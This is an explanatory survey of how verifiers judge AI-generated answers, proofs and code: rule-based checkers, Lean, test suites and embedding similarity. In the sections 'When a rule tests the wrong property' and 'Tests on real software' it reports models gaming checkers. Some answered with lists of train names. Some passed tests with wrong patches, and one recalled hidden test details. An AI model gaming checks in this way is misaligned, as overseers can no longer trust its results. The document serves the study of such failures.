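Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 answers from two ordinary models and two reasoning models. They gave GPT-4o each question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and used it to label the answer right or wrong. To test these labels, two people separately judged 1,000 examples, including 200 from a general-science dataset. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o's labels and the human judgements was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

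They then ran three popular checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. In mathematics, at least about 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct. But the checkers also rejected many correct answers, especially in general science and on Skywork-OR1, a challenging mathematics dataset.

| Checker | Recall, average of four mathematics datasets | Recall, Skywork-OR1 | Recall, general science |
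|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 93% | 88% | 47% |

The average recall of 86% that Huang and colleagues emphasise matches that of the VERL checker, which mostly compares text. The other two checkers can interpret LaTeX. This helped considerably in mathematics, but they still rejected about half of the correct science answers.

Recall also fell as generators improved. The Hugging Face checker's recall averaged 92% for the two reasoning models, lower than for the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models solve and whose answers the rules often misjudge. A developer who switches to a better generator may therefore underestimate the improvement.

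The checkers' high precision may not hold on harder problems. If 80% of a generator's answers are correct, a checker with 93% recall and 99% precision accepts 3.8% of the wrong ones. With the same error rates on a problem where only 1% of answers are correct, its precision would be 20%.

Other evidence also indicates that answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, most often differing from the reference in language, formatting or notation. This is a share of the rejections, so it doesn't give the checker's recall. In another study, 16.4% of the collected answers that a checker had marked wrong were correct, and had been rejected because the reference was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form.

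Matching gets harder as answers get more complicated. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied problems whose answers are matrices, sets, equations and piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases in which Hugging Face's checker, Math-Verify, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model about whether an answer matched the reference. Human judges sided with o3 in 94% of them. This is a reason to back up a rule-based checker with a model when answers are complex, though it doesn't give either verifier's overall error rate, because the sample leaves out cases where the two agreed.

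*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) investigates which differences cause checkers to reject answers, without using any model's answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning and had four checker configurations compare each rewrite with the original. Any rejection is certainly an error, so nobody has to label it. Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle.

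| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Text, numeric and symbolic comparison in turn | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions, which crashed it |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

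Most of these failures would be easy to fix. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting, the LaTeX one. Both Math-Verify settings accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected it when a full stop or a line break followed. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of all rewrites, so a model's benchmark score can depend on a setting that researchers rarely report. The second configuration in the table was right whenever it returned a verdict, but it returned none on 12.7% of the rewrites.

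Xin reports separately on answer formats that a checker may not be designed to handle. Math-Verify's LaTeX setting accepted all 20 answers written with a percent sign, while its plain setting and the text normaliser accepted none.

These percentages don't predict recall on real answers, because models don't produce all the rewrites equally often. They also depend on the reference answers, which include 2,000 synthetic ones that Xin wrote to cover rare forms such as sets and intervals. Without those 2,000, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the text normaliser falls slightly behind the configuration that compares answers in three ways.

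Xin also tested wrong answers that differed from the reference by one. Three configurations rejected all of them. The one that compares in three ways accepted them all when the reference was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest. Its tolerance was one ten-thousandth of the reference, so 10,001 matched 10,000. Overall it accepted 16% of these wrong answers, but that average would mislead anyone working with only small or only large numbers. Comparing whole numbers exactly would remove the error.

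Checkers written for particular tasks can be more accurate, but they still make similar errors. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit in which checkers for scientific computing tasks accepted 3 of 800 outputs known to be invalid and rejected 6 of 400 known to be valid. Two of the three false acceptances were circuit values off by one unit but within a relative tolerance. All six false rejections were correct surfaces that the candidate had divided into a different mesh of polygons.

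### Rules that need no reference answer

Many tasks state conditions that a solution must meet, and a rule can check these directly. For an equation, the rule can check a proposed solution by substitution. For example, squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x gives two possible solutions, 3 and −2. Substituting 3 gives 3 = 3, but substituting −2 gives 2 = −2, so the rule accepts 3 and rejects −2. Substitution doesn't show whether a list of solutions is complete. If the task is to find every solution of x² = 4, a candidate that gives only x = 2 passes.

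For a timetable of meetings, a rule might check that every meeting appears once, that no two meetings use the same room at the same time, and that nobody has to attend two meetings at once. Each check is a simple comparison. If the programmer forgets the last check, the rule will accept timetables that put the same person in two rooms at once, and searching through more candidates won't fix that.

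Some of these tasks are, like Sudoku, far harder to solve than to check. The blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair.

Another example from the post, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, is only partly checkable. A rule can confirm that a route visits every city and add up its length, so a search can rank candidates by length. But the rule can't easily confirm that no shorter route exists.

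Format checks are the weakest rules of this kind. They confirm, for example, that a file has the required fields or that a date exists. They rarely reject a correct candidate, but they accept most wrong ones. If 20% of candidates are correct, and a format check accepts all the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones, only about 22% of the accepted candidates are correct. The check is still worth running first because it takes almost no compute and filters out malformed candidates before a slower verifier runs.

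### When a rule tests the wrong property

A rule-based checker may test for a property that correct candidates share but wrong ones can also have. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) report a case of this. They gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a logical rule that explains the difference. In their simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

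The checker applied each candidate to the listed trains and compared the results with the trains' known directions. The answer "train0 goes east" also passes this check, although it explains nothing and doesn't help predict the direction of any other train.

To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same candidate again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. They gave each model 250 problems at each of four difficulty levels. On the hardest level, the results included these:

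| Model | Passed both checks | Passed only before renaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% |

The original checker would have accepted about 77% of GPT-5 nano's answers, although only about 4% of those were real rules. Some of the lists were hard to spot by eye. For example, one of GPT-5's answers looked like a general rule but defined an eastbound train as one containing any of several named cars.

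Only models trained against automatic checkers gave such answers, although Helff and colleagues had to presume how the closed models were trained. Some models with this training gave none, including Olmo 3 32B. Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, gave 13 such answers. In a more direct test, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. The copy rewarded using the original checker learned to exploit it, but the copy rewarded using renamed trains did not.

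Renaming does not remove every loophole. For example, if every eastbound train on the list happens to have a short car, a rule about short cars passes both checks, even if the intended rule was about colour.

### What Lean certifies

Lean is the strictest rule-based checker in common use. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Proofs normally rely on at most three standard axioms. *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026), a result in complexity theory with proofs in Lean, lists them as propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound and reports a check that its proofs use no others. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other.

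Apart from bugs in Lean, the kernel never accepts an invalid proof of the statement it was given. A search can therefore try as many proofs as its compute budget allows without becoming more likely to accept an invalid one. The kernel also rejects sound arguments that skip a step, even one obvious to any mathematician, so the generator has to write far more detail than in an ordinary proof and may need more attempts.

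This guarantee covers only the formal statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that the kernel doesn't check whether the statement matches the intended problem or whether the original problem was sound. One problem in ProverBench, a set of theorems for testing AI provers, had two variables swapped in the original wording, so even a perfect translation would have been wrong.

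### Errors in the formal statement

Translation errors are easy to miss because some operations in Lean differ from ordinary mathematics. When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, the result never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Dividing by zero also gives zero. If "a − b + b = a" is translated using natural numbers, no prover can prove it, because the statement is false when a = 2 and b = 3, which give 3 on the left.

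Other errors make a problem too easy. In an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, the Lean translation of one problem assumed that N was the smallest number with a certain property. But under the definition the translation used, it was easy to prove in Lean that a smaller number had the property too. This contradicted the assumption, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a trivial proof was enough to solve the problem.

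Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to detect such errors and ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The programs produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced a machine-checkable demonstration of the fault, such as a counterexample. Many of the other warnings mark places where an error is merely possible, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero.

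The same problem can appear in several versions and trigger several warnings, so neither number gives the share of faulty problems. More than half of the 398 demonstrated faults came from ProverBench, mostly because its files declared statements as axioms, which a prover can "prove" by citing them.

The errors can raise or lower benchmark scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 impossible problems and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the uncorrected versions, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, other researchers had repaired statements that were weaker than the original problems, and the provers' success rates were lower on the repaired versions.

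A search wastes effort on an impossible statement, but it can报 falsely appear to succeed on one that is weaker than intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that was weaker than he had intended. Nobody noticed until Aristotle, an AI prover, found a trivial proof of it. The kernel could not detect the error because the proof was valid.

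Language models can help find translation errors, but people still have to review the results. On 92 problems with known faults or corrections, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. A model asked for a simple verdict can also miss a serious error. *Fyan* (2026), which presents a system for auditing translations, describes a statement that a language model approved even though a misplaced delimiter in a sum had made it false. When a model translates each candidate during a search, these errors make the whole verifier less accurate. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translated answers into Lean, then tried to prove them, and achieved a precision of 84.5%.

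### Checking the checker

The software around the kernel can fail as well. Before version 4.20, a bug in Lean let the apply? command report success without the kernel checking a proof in the usual way. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover, depended on this bug. The Lean community has since released comparator, a tool that restricts which axioms and proof methods a submission may use. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers uses it to check solutions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator but note that it doesn't cover every failure, including bugs like the one in apply?.

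A formal statement is easier to trust if people examined it before the search began. Anthropic reports that when Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a comparator confirmed that it proved the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalising the theorem by another route, measured the proof at 13.4 million lines. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard looked for cheating because a determined agent could in principle exploit a bug in Lean to prove anything. He had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, which left about 100 lines to inspect.

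A library may have no statement of a new theorem to compare with. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, settling a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about how hard it is to compute the permanent of an n × n grid of numbers. Each way of choosing one number from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half of the products.

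Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that known methods compute the determinant of an n × n matrix with polynomially many additions and multiplications. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent requires at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for large n, where c is a positive constant. No polynomial number of operations is enough, because n^k equals 2^(k log n) and c(log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for every k.

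Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that the paper with the claimed proof is 70 pages long and its Lean version is about 73,000 lines. Lean checks all those lines, so a reader can focus on the final statement and the definitions behind it, such as those of a circuit and its size.

Those definitions need extra care in fields that Lean's libraries barely cover. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026), another complexity result with Lean proofs written by Claude, includes its own definitions of arithmetic circuits and warns that they could contain errors even though its author inspected them. One safeguard is to define the same thing in two ways. *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* represents circuits both as ordered lists and as graphs, and uses Lean to prove that the two compute the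 same function. For VP ≠ VNP, readers can compare two separate formalisations. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Anthropic released a proof with a formal version and OpenAI did the same about four hours later.

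## Running candidates against test cases

A test suite checks a program only on the inputs the suite's author chose, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. A Lean proof, by contrast, covers every case of the statement it proves. Developers still rely on tests because few programs come with a formal statement to prove, and because a computer can run the same tests on thousands of candidates.

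### From candidate to verdict

A harness, the software that runs the tests, typically works in six steps:

1. It places the candidate in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own copy of the files and usually no network access. A faulty program then can't damage the machine, change the tests or affect the next candidate.
2. It limits time and memory, so that a program stuck in an endless loop counts as a failure.
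3. It runs the candidate on each test's input.
4. It compares each output with the expected one, or applies a rule that recognises any valid output.
5. It scores the candidate, either as pass or fail or by the share of tests passed.
6. It repeats the run if results may vary, for example because the program uses random numbers.

Tight limits can cause correct but slow programs to fail. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, the maintainers first ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. The sandbox should also fix the version of every library. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*,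 warn that test environments drift as outside software changes. They found defects of various kinds in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and agents' scores rose by up to 12 points after the repairs.

Comparing outputs can give the wrong result even when the programs run properly. Brown and colleagues ran the known correct solutions in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, through its tests. On 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, the tests rejected at least one correct program. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but their tests accepted only one. Other tests used invalid inputs, such as a zero where the problem description specifies a positive number.

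A harness should also calculate the values it grades instead of relying on those the program reports. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found that one of their own tasks, on simulating fluid flow, accepted a 134-line program that simulated nothing. The program evaluated formulas printed in the task description and reported an error measure of zero, which the harness accepted without checking.

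Scoring candidates by the share of tests they pass helps a search that needs graded scores, but it is risky as a rule for accepting them. Three of Liu and colleagues' criteria required a candidate to pass 90% of cases. With 13 circuit designs, passing 12 earned full marks, so a circuit proven wrong on one design still passed. A tolerance makes sense for a numerical approximation, but one failed test of exact behaviour proves the program wrong.

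Repeated runs matter because some tests are flaky, meaning they give different results on the same candidate. Brown and colleagues found flaky tests in 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems. Two of those problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a program that doesn't sort its output passes only when the order happens to be right. If such a program passes 30% of the time, requiring three passes in a row cuts its chance of acceptance to 2.7%. But a correct program that passes 95% of the time then has only an 86% chance of acceptance, so it is better to repair a flaky test than to keep repeating it.

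### Visible and hidden tests

A search can use visible tests to filter, rank and revise candidates, while hidden tests grade only the candidate it finally submits. If the same tests are used for both, the score is the share of problems on which at least one candidate passed, which can be high even if no candidate is correct. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but each of its wrong programs has a 5% chance of passing the tests. With 100 independent candidates, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one passes and the problem is counted as solved.

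SWE-bench takes its tasks from bugs that developers have already fixed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has tests that fail until the bug is fixed, and regression tests that pass both before and after the fix. The model can't see either set. Someone fixing a new bug can usually run existing regression tests, but someone still has to write tests for the fix. The 56% coverage that Brown and colleagues reached on SWE-bench Lite is therefore an upper limit for a search without those tests.

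Hidden tests can also leak through training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software.

### A wrong program that passes three tests

This is version C of the interval function in Python:

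```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = end
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The fifth line should keep the larger of the two ends, but it always takes the newer one. Suppose the test writer has decided that touching intervals should merge.

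| Input | Expected output | Output of version C |
|---|---|---|
| [1,3], [2,6], [8,10] | [1,6], [8,10] | [1,6], [8,10] |
| [8,10], [2,6], [1,3] | [1,6], [8,10] | [1,6], [8,10] |
| [1,4], [4,5] | [1,5] | [1,5] |
| [1,10], [2,3] | [1,10] | [1,3] |

The first three tests are reasonable. The second catches version B, which does not sort, and the third catches version D, which does not merge touching intervals. Version C passes all three and fails only the fourth, where one interval lies inside another.

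Test suites are often judged by code coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests run (unrelated to coverage in a search). It doesn't help here, because the first test alone runs every line of version C and takes both branches. Random inputs are more likely to expose the bug. If the four ends of two intervals are random and distinct, one interval lies inside the other a third of the time, so ten random pairs would all miss the bug with probability (2/3)^10, or 1.7%. But someone, or a program already known to be correct, has to supply the expected outputs.

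### How thin test suites mislead

HumanEval comes with a reference program, meant to be correct, for each of its 164 problems, so researchers could generate many more tests automatically. Liu, Xia and colleagues built a system called EvalPlus to do this in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs per problem, and a program altered them repeatedly, for example by changing a number by one or repeating an item in a list. The reference program supplied the expected outputs. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1.

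Pass rates fell for almost all of the 26 models studied. The largest relative drop was 19.3% with one attempt per problem and 28.9% with 100. In one typical error, which the original tests happened to miss, ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the elements shared by two lists and then converted them to a set, which lost the order.

With many attempts, the drop in pass rate can understate how much the original tests harm a search. ChatGPT's pass rate with 100 attempts fell only from 94.0% to 91.1%, because at least one of the 100 programs usually passed the larger suite too. But a search using the original tests would have to choose among all the programs that passed them, including the wrong ones. Stroebl and colleagues later measured how much this limits accuracy.

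Liu, Xia and colleagues also rewrote all the reference programs for EvalPlus and found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. One date-checking program rejected 31 December because of a missing pair of brackets. A test suite that took its expected outputs from this program would reject correct candidates.

Longer test suites can introduce new false rejections. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the extended tests had falsely rejected the rest.

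### Tests on real software

Tests written for a real bug fix can also reject other fixes that work, because their author was checking one particular fix. For the 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. For example, one suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that gave the function another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

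OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. On tasks like these, more attempts help only if the generator guesses the missing detail.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict and others too weak. For 9.4% of all tasks, human reviewers most often chose weak tests as the main fault, compared with 4.1% for an automated review.

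Other audits look for patches (proposed changes to existing code) that pass their tests but are wrong. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 4,487 passing patches from recent models and write new tests for requirements that each patch might violate. A test counted only if the reference patch passed it, the candidate failed it and a second model agreed that the task required the behaviour it tested. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing patches were wrong.

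The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, where experts wrote the tests specifically for the benchmark. DeepSWE accounted for 80% of the patches found to be wrong, so it largely determines the overall figure.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found a far lower rate on DeepSWE. Of 1,344 passing patches, 542, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference on a stated task requirement. But two model reviewers agreed that only 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, or 0.9% of all passing patches. Rajan describes this as a lower bound. The two audits used different patches and models, but the similarity between 40% and 43.5% suggests that much of the disagreement between them is about which differences count as errors. No person labelled the patches in Rajan's audit, so the true rate remains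 uncertain.

Rajan also measured how easily a model could find a wrong patch when it tried to pass the tests without properly fixing the bug, using 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference on 22.4% of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Some of these differences may be harmless. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions. The model also saw part of the reference patch, and without it Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%.

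These percentages are the share of tasks whose tests a wrong solution can pass, while Yao and colleagues' 7.6% is the share of wrong patches among those that models submitted in ordinary use. The 7.6% figure is the better guide for best-of-N, but a search that adapts to the tests may come closer to the higher percentages.

Test suites can still have gaps after extensive repairs. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. In a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, the tests for 23 still accepted a patch that failed an additional test that the reference solution passed.

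A patch can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the software's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests. The reviewers rejected some patches for poor code quality and others for bugs or damage to other parts of the software.

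The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents could not respond to reviewers' comments, whereas a human developer could. The result is therefore weak evidence about current models, but it shows that code can pass the tests without being ready to use.

### When nobody has written any tests

A developer can ask a language model to write the tests. The model can easily produce inputs, but to give the expected output it has to solve the problem correctly for each input, and it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused errors in its programs. A model that wrongly treats touching intervals as separate will write a test that rejects version A and accepts version D.

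If a candidate must pass every test, even a low rate of wrong tests can cause most correct programs to be rejected. When each of ten tests independently has a 10% chance of a wrong expected output, a correct program passes all ten only 35% of the time. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B wrote correct tests less often than correct programs on MBPP. Using its tests to rank candidates gave worse results than not ranking them, even after a majority vote on the tests.

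That model is small and old, but newer ones also write many faulty tests. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block specific wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. The causes included wrong import paths and expectations that contradicted the documentation. Running each test on the reference patch filters out these tests, but some of the remaining ones also passed on the wrong patch they were meant to block.

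Model-written tests can be valuable when there is a reference solution to check them against. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes strengthening 4,909 of 5,351 test suites that were too weak, accepting a new test only if the reference patch passed it. A model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while one trained on the same tasks with the old tests had reached at most 55.5 after 350. Models can also be trained to write better tests. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a model learns to write tests by running them on the faulty code, the reference fix and up to eight candidate patches already labelled right or wrong. The better its tests separate the right patches from the wrong ones, the more reward it gets.

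A search on a new problem has no reference outputs to check against, but it can run all the candidates on the same inputs and group those that return identical outputs. Programs with completely different code can fall into the same group. The search then submits a program from the largest group, as in majority voting. The inputs must be varied enough to separate programs that behave differently. For example, versions A to D all return the same answer on the original interval example.

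*CodeT*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), is an early method that combines agreement among programs with model-written tests. The same model writes the programs and the tests. The method groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. Suppose a model writes 12 interval functions and five tests. The table above shows four of the tests, and the fifth has a wrong expected output that no program returns.

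| Programs like | Number of programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (correct) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Version B | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Version C | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Version D | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Choosing the largest group would select version C, but version A has the highest score. The wrong test doesn't affect the choice, because every group fails it. With one more program like version C, however, the wrong group would score 18 to version A's 16 and be chosen. The method works only if the model's correct programs behave alike and its incorrect ones fail in different ways.

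Agreement can mislead even when the programs come from different models. Liu, Dai and colleagues treated such agreement as a sign that their own reference might be faulty. The reference was faulty in one case, where three models returned exactly the same currency figures, because it had used a scale factor that the task never defined. In another case, four candidates agreed on an area, but the reference was still right. The task's own software had repaired a self-intersecting shape before measuring its area, and the grading code had not.

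The third option is to look for inputs on which candidates disagree, then ask a person or a stronger model which output is right. For the interval function, knowing what [1,10] and [2,3] should become is enough to eliminate every program like version C. This saves effort because nobody has to decide the expected output where all the programs agree, but it can't reveal a mistake they all share.

When two programs behave differently, neither is necessarily wrong, since the task may allow both behaviours. Rajan ran 873 patches that had passed their tests and entered a model's training data. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on at least one input. Only 19.4% differed on an input described in the bug report, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong.

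*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports that models struggle on hard problems both when they write tests and when they predict directly whether a program is correct. Combining the two methods worked consistently better than using either alone. Models also produced more accurate and varied test suites when they wrote tests one after another than when they wrote each independently.

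### Accuracy and cost

Running every test on every candidate can take longer than generating the candidates. The simplest way to save time is to stop at the first failure, which never changes a pass-or-fail verdict. Another is to remove redundant tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues cut their 764 tests per problem to about 16, keeping only enough to catch the same wrong programs and artificial bugs and run the same branches. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the short suite and 76.2% on the full one. When they chose tests only to cover the same branches, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, close to its 88.4% on the benchmark's original tests, so most of the wrong programs that the original tests missed still passed.

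*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers that need less computation, including a ranker, which is a small language model trained to score programs without running them. Each method chose one of 64 programs written by a 7-billion-parameter generator. The speeds are for CodeContests, on hardware of roughly equal cost.

| Method | Correct, CodeContests | Programs checked per second | Correct, HumanEval |
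|---|---|---|---|
| Most common program, no tests | 2.6% | 64,778 | 84.2% |
| Ranker with 1.5 billion parameters | 6.3% | 23 | 81.4% |
| First test, then most common program | 15.7% | 132 | 87.6% |
| First ten tests, then most common program | 17.1% | 121 | 92.5% |
| First ten tests, then ranker | 18.1% | 66 | 90.1% |
| All tests | 20.7% | 3 | 96.0% |

Running a single test helped far more than using the ranker on CodeContests, and running ten tests was also faster. Adding the ranker after ten tests gained one point on CodeContests but lost two on HumanEval. The ranker often gave high scores to programs with small bugs, and the tests removed many of these. Checking only the syntax removed just 1.3% of candidates on average. Randomly chosen tests filtered about as well as the first ones in the suite, so the choice of tests for a fast filter needs little care.

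The bottom row is the best possible result by definition, because Orlanski and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests. The comparison therefore shows how well a faster method reproduces the full suite's results, but does not measure errors in the suite. It also covers only single-file programs. Rankers may be more useful for large software projects, where even setting up the environment can be slow.

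Writing new tests for each candidate costs much more. Based on Yao and colleagues' figures, a full audit of 2,931 passing patches from three benchmarks cost an estimated $26,000 in model fees, or roughly $9 per patch. A cheaper version examined only a few patches per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others. It cost $4,037 and caught 72% of the patches the full audit had rejected, but about half of the patches it rejected had passed the full audit.

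## Scoring candidates by embedding similarity

An encoder, the model that produces embeddings, can process any text, including prose answers that can't be run like a program. It turns each text into a vector, and simple arithmetic compares any two vectors. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer, 2026) gives low cost as the main attraction of this method. Comparing 250 exam solutions with one another means comparing 31,125 pairs. A language model would have to process both solutions in every pair, whereas an encoder processes each solution once.

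The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Many systems first scale every vector to length 1, so the cosine is just u · v.

The cosine can also be negative, down to −1, but opposite statements rarely score that low. Encoders learn to place texts close together if they appear in similar contexts, as a sentence and its negation often do.

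A search can use cosine similarity in three ways:

- To compare a candidate with a reference answer, accepting it if the similarity exceeds a threshold.
- To compare the candidates with one another and submit the one most like the rest. This needs no reference answer.
- To remove near-duplicates, so that a slower verifier doesn't check almost the same candidate twice.

### Choosing the candidate most like the rest

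Majority voting needs a rule for deciding which answers are the same. With embeddings, answers can instead support one another to different degrees. Let u₁ to u_N be the vectors of N candidates, all scaled to length 1, and let c be their mean. The squared distance from candidate i to the mean is

|u_i − c|² = 1 − 2(u_i · c) + |c|².

Only the middle term differs between candidates, so the candidate nearest the mean is the one with the largest u_i · c. Since c is the mean of all the vectors,

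u_i · c = (1/N) × (cos(u_i, u₁) + … + cos(u_i, u_N)).

If embeddings have unit length, the dot product of a candidate's embedding with the mean embedding is the candidate's average similarity to all N candidates, including itself. The comparison with itself adds the same 1/N to every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The candidate nearest the mean therefore has the highest average similarity to the rest, and finding it takes N comparisons instead of one for every pair.

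Picking the candidate with the highest average similarity is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding, a rule that machine translation researchers have used for decades. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) explain the reasoning in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. The ideal choice is the translation with the lowest expected loss, or risk, over the distribution of possible true translations. That distribution is unknown, so the rule uses the generator's own samples in its place and maximizes similarity instead of minimizing loss. It therefore selects the generator's most typical answer, which may be wrong.

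For example, suppose three candidates have vectors at 0, 10 and 90 degrees.

| Candidate | Average similarity to the other two | Distance to the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 10° | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 90° | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The search selects the candidate at 10 degrees because it is very close to the candidate at 0 degrees and, of those two, is slightly closer to the candidate at 90 degrees. If the candidate at 90 degrees is correct, the search submits a wrong answer.

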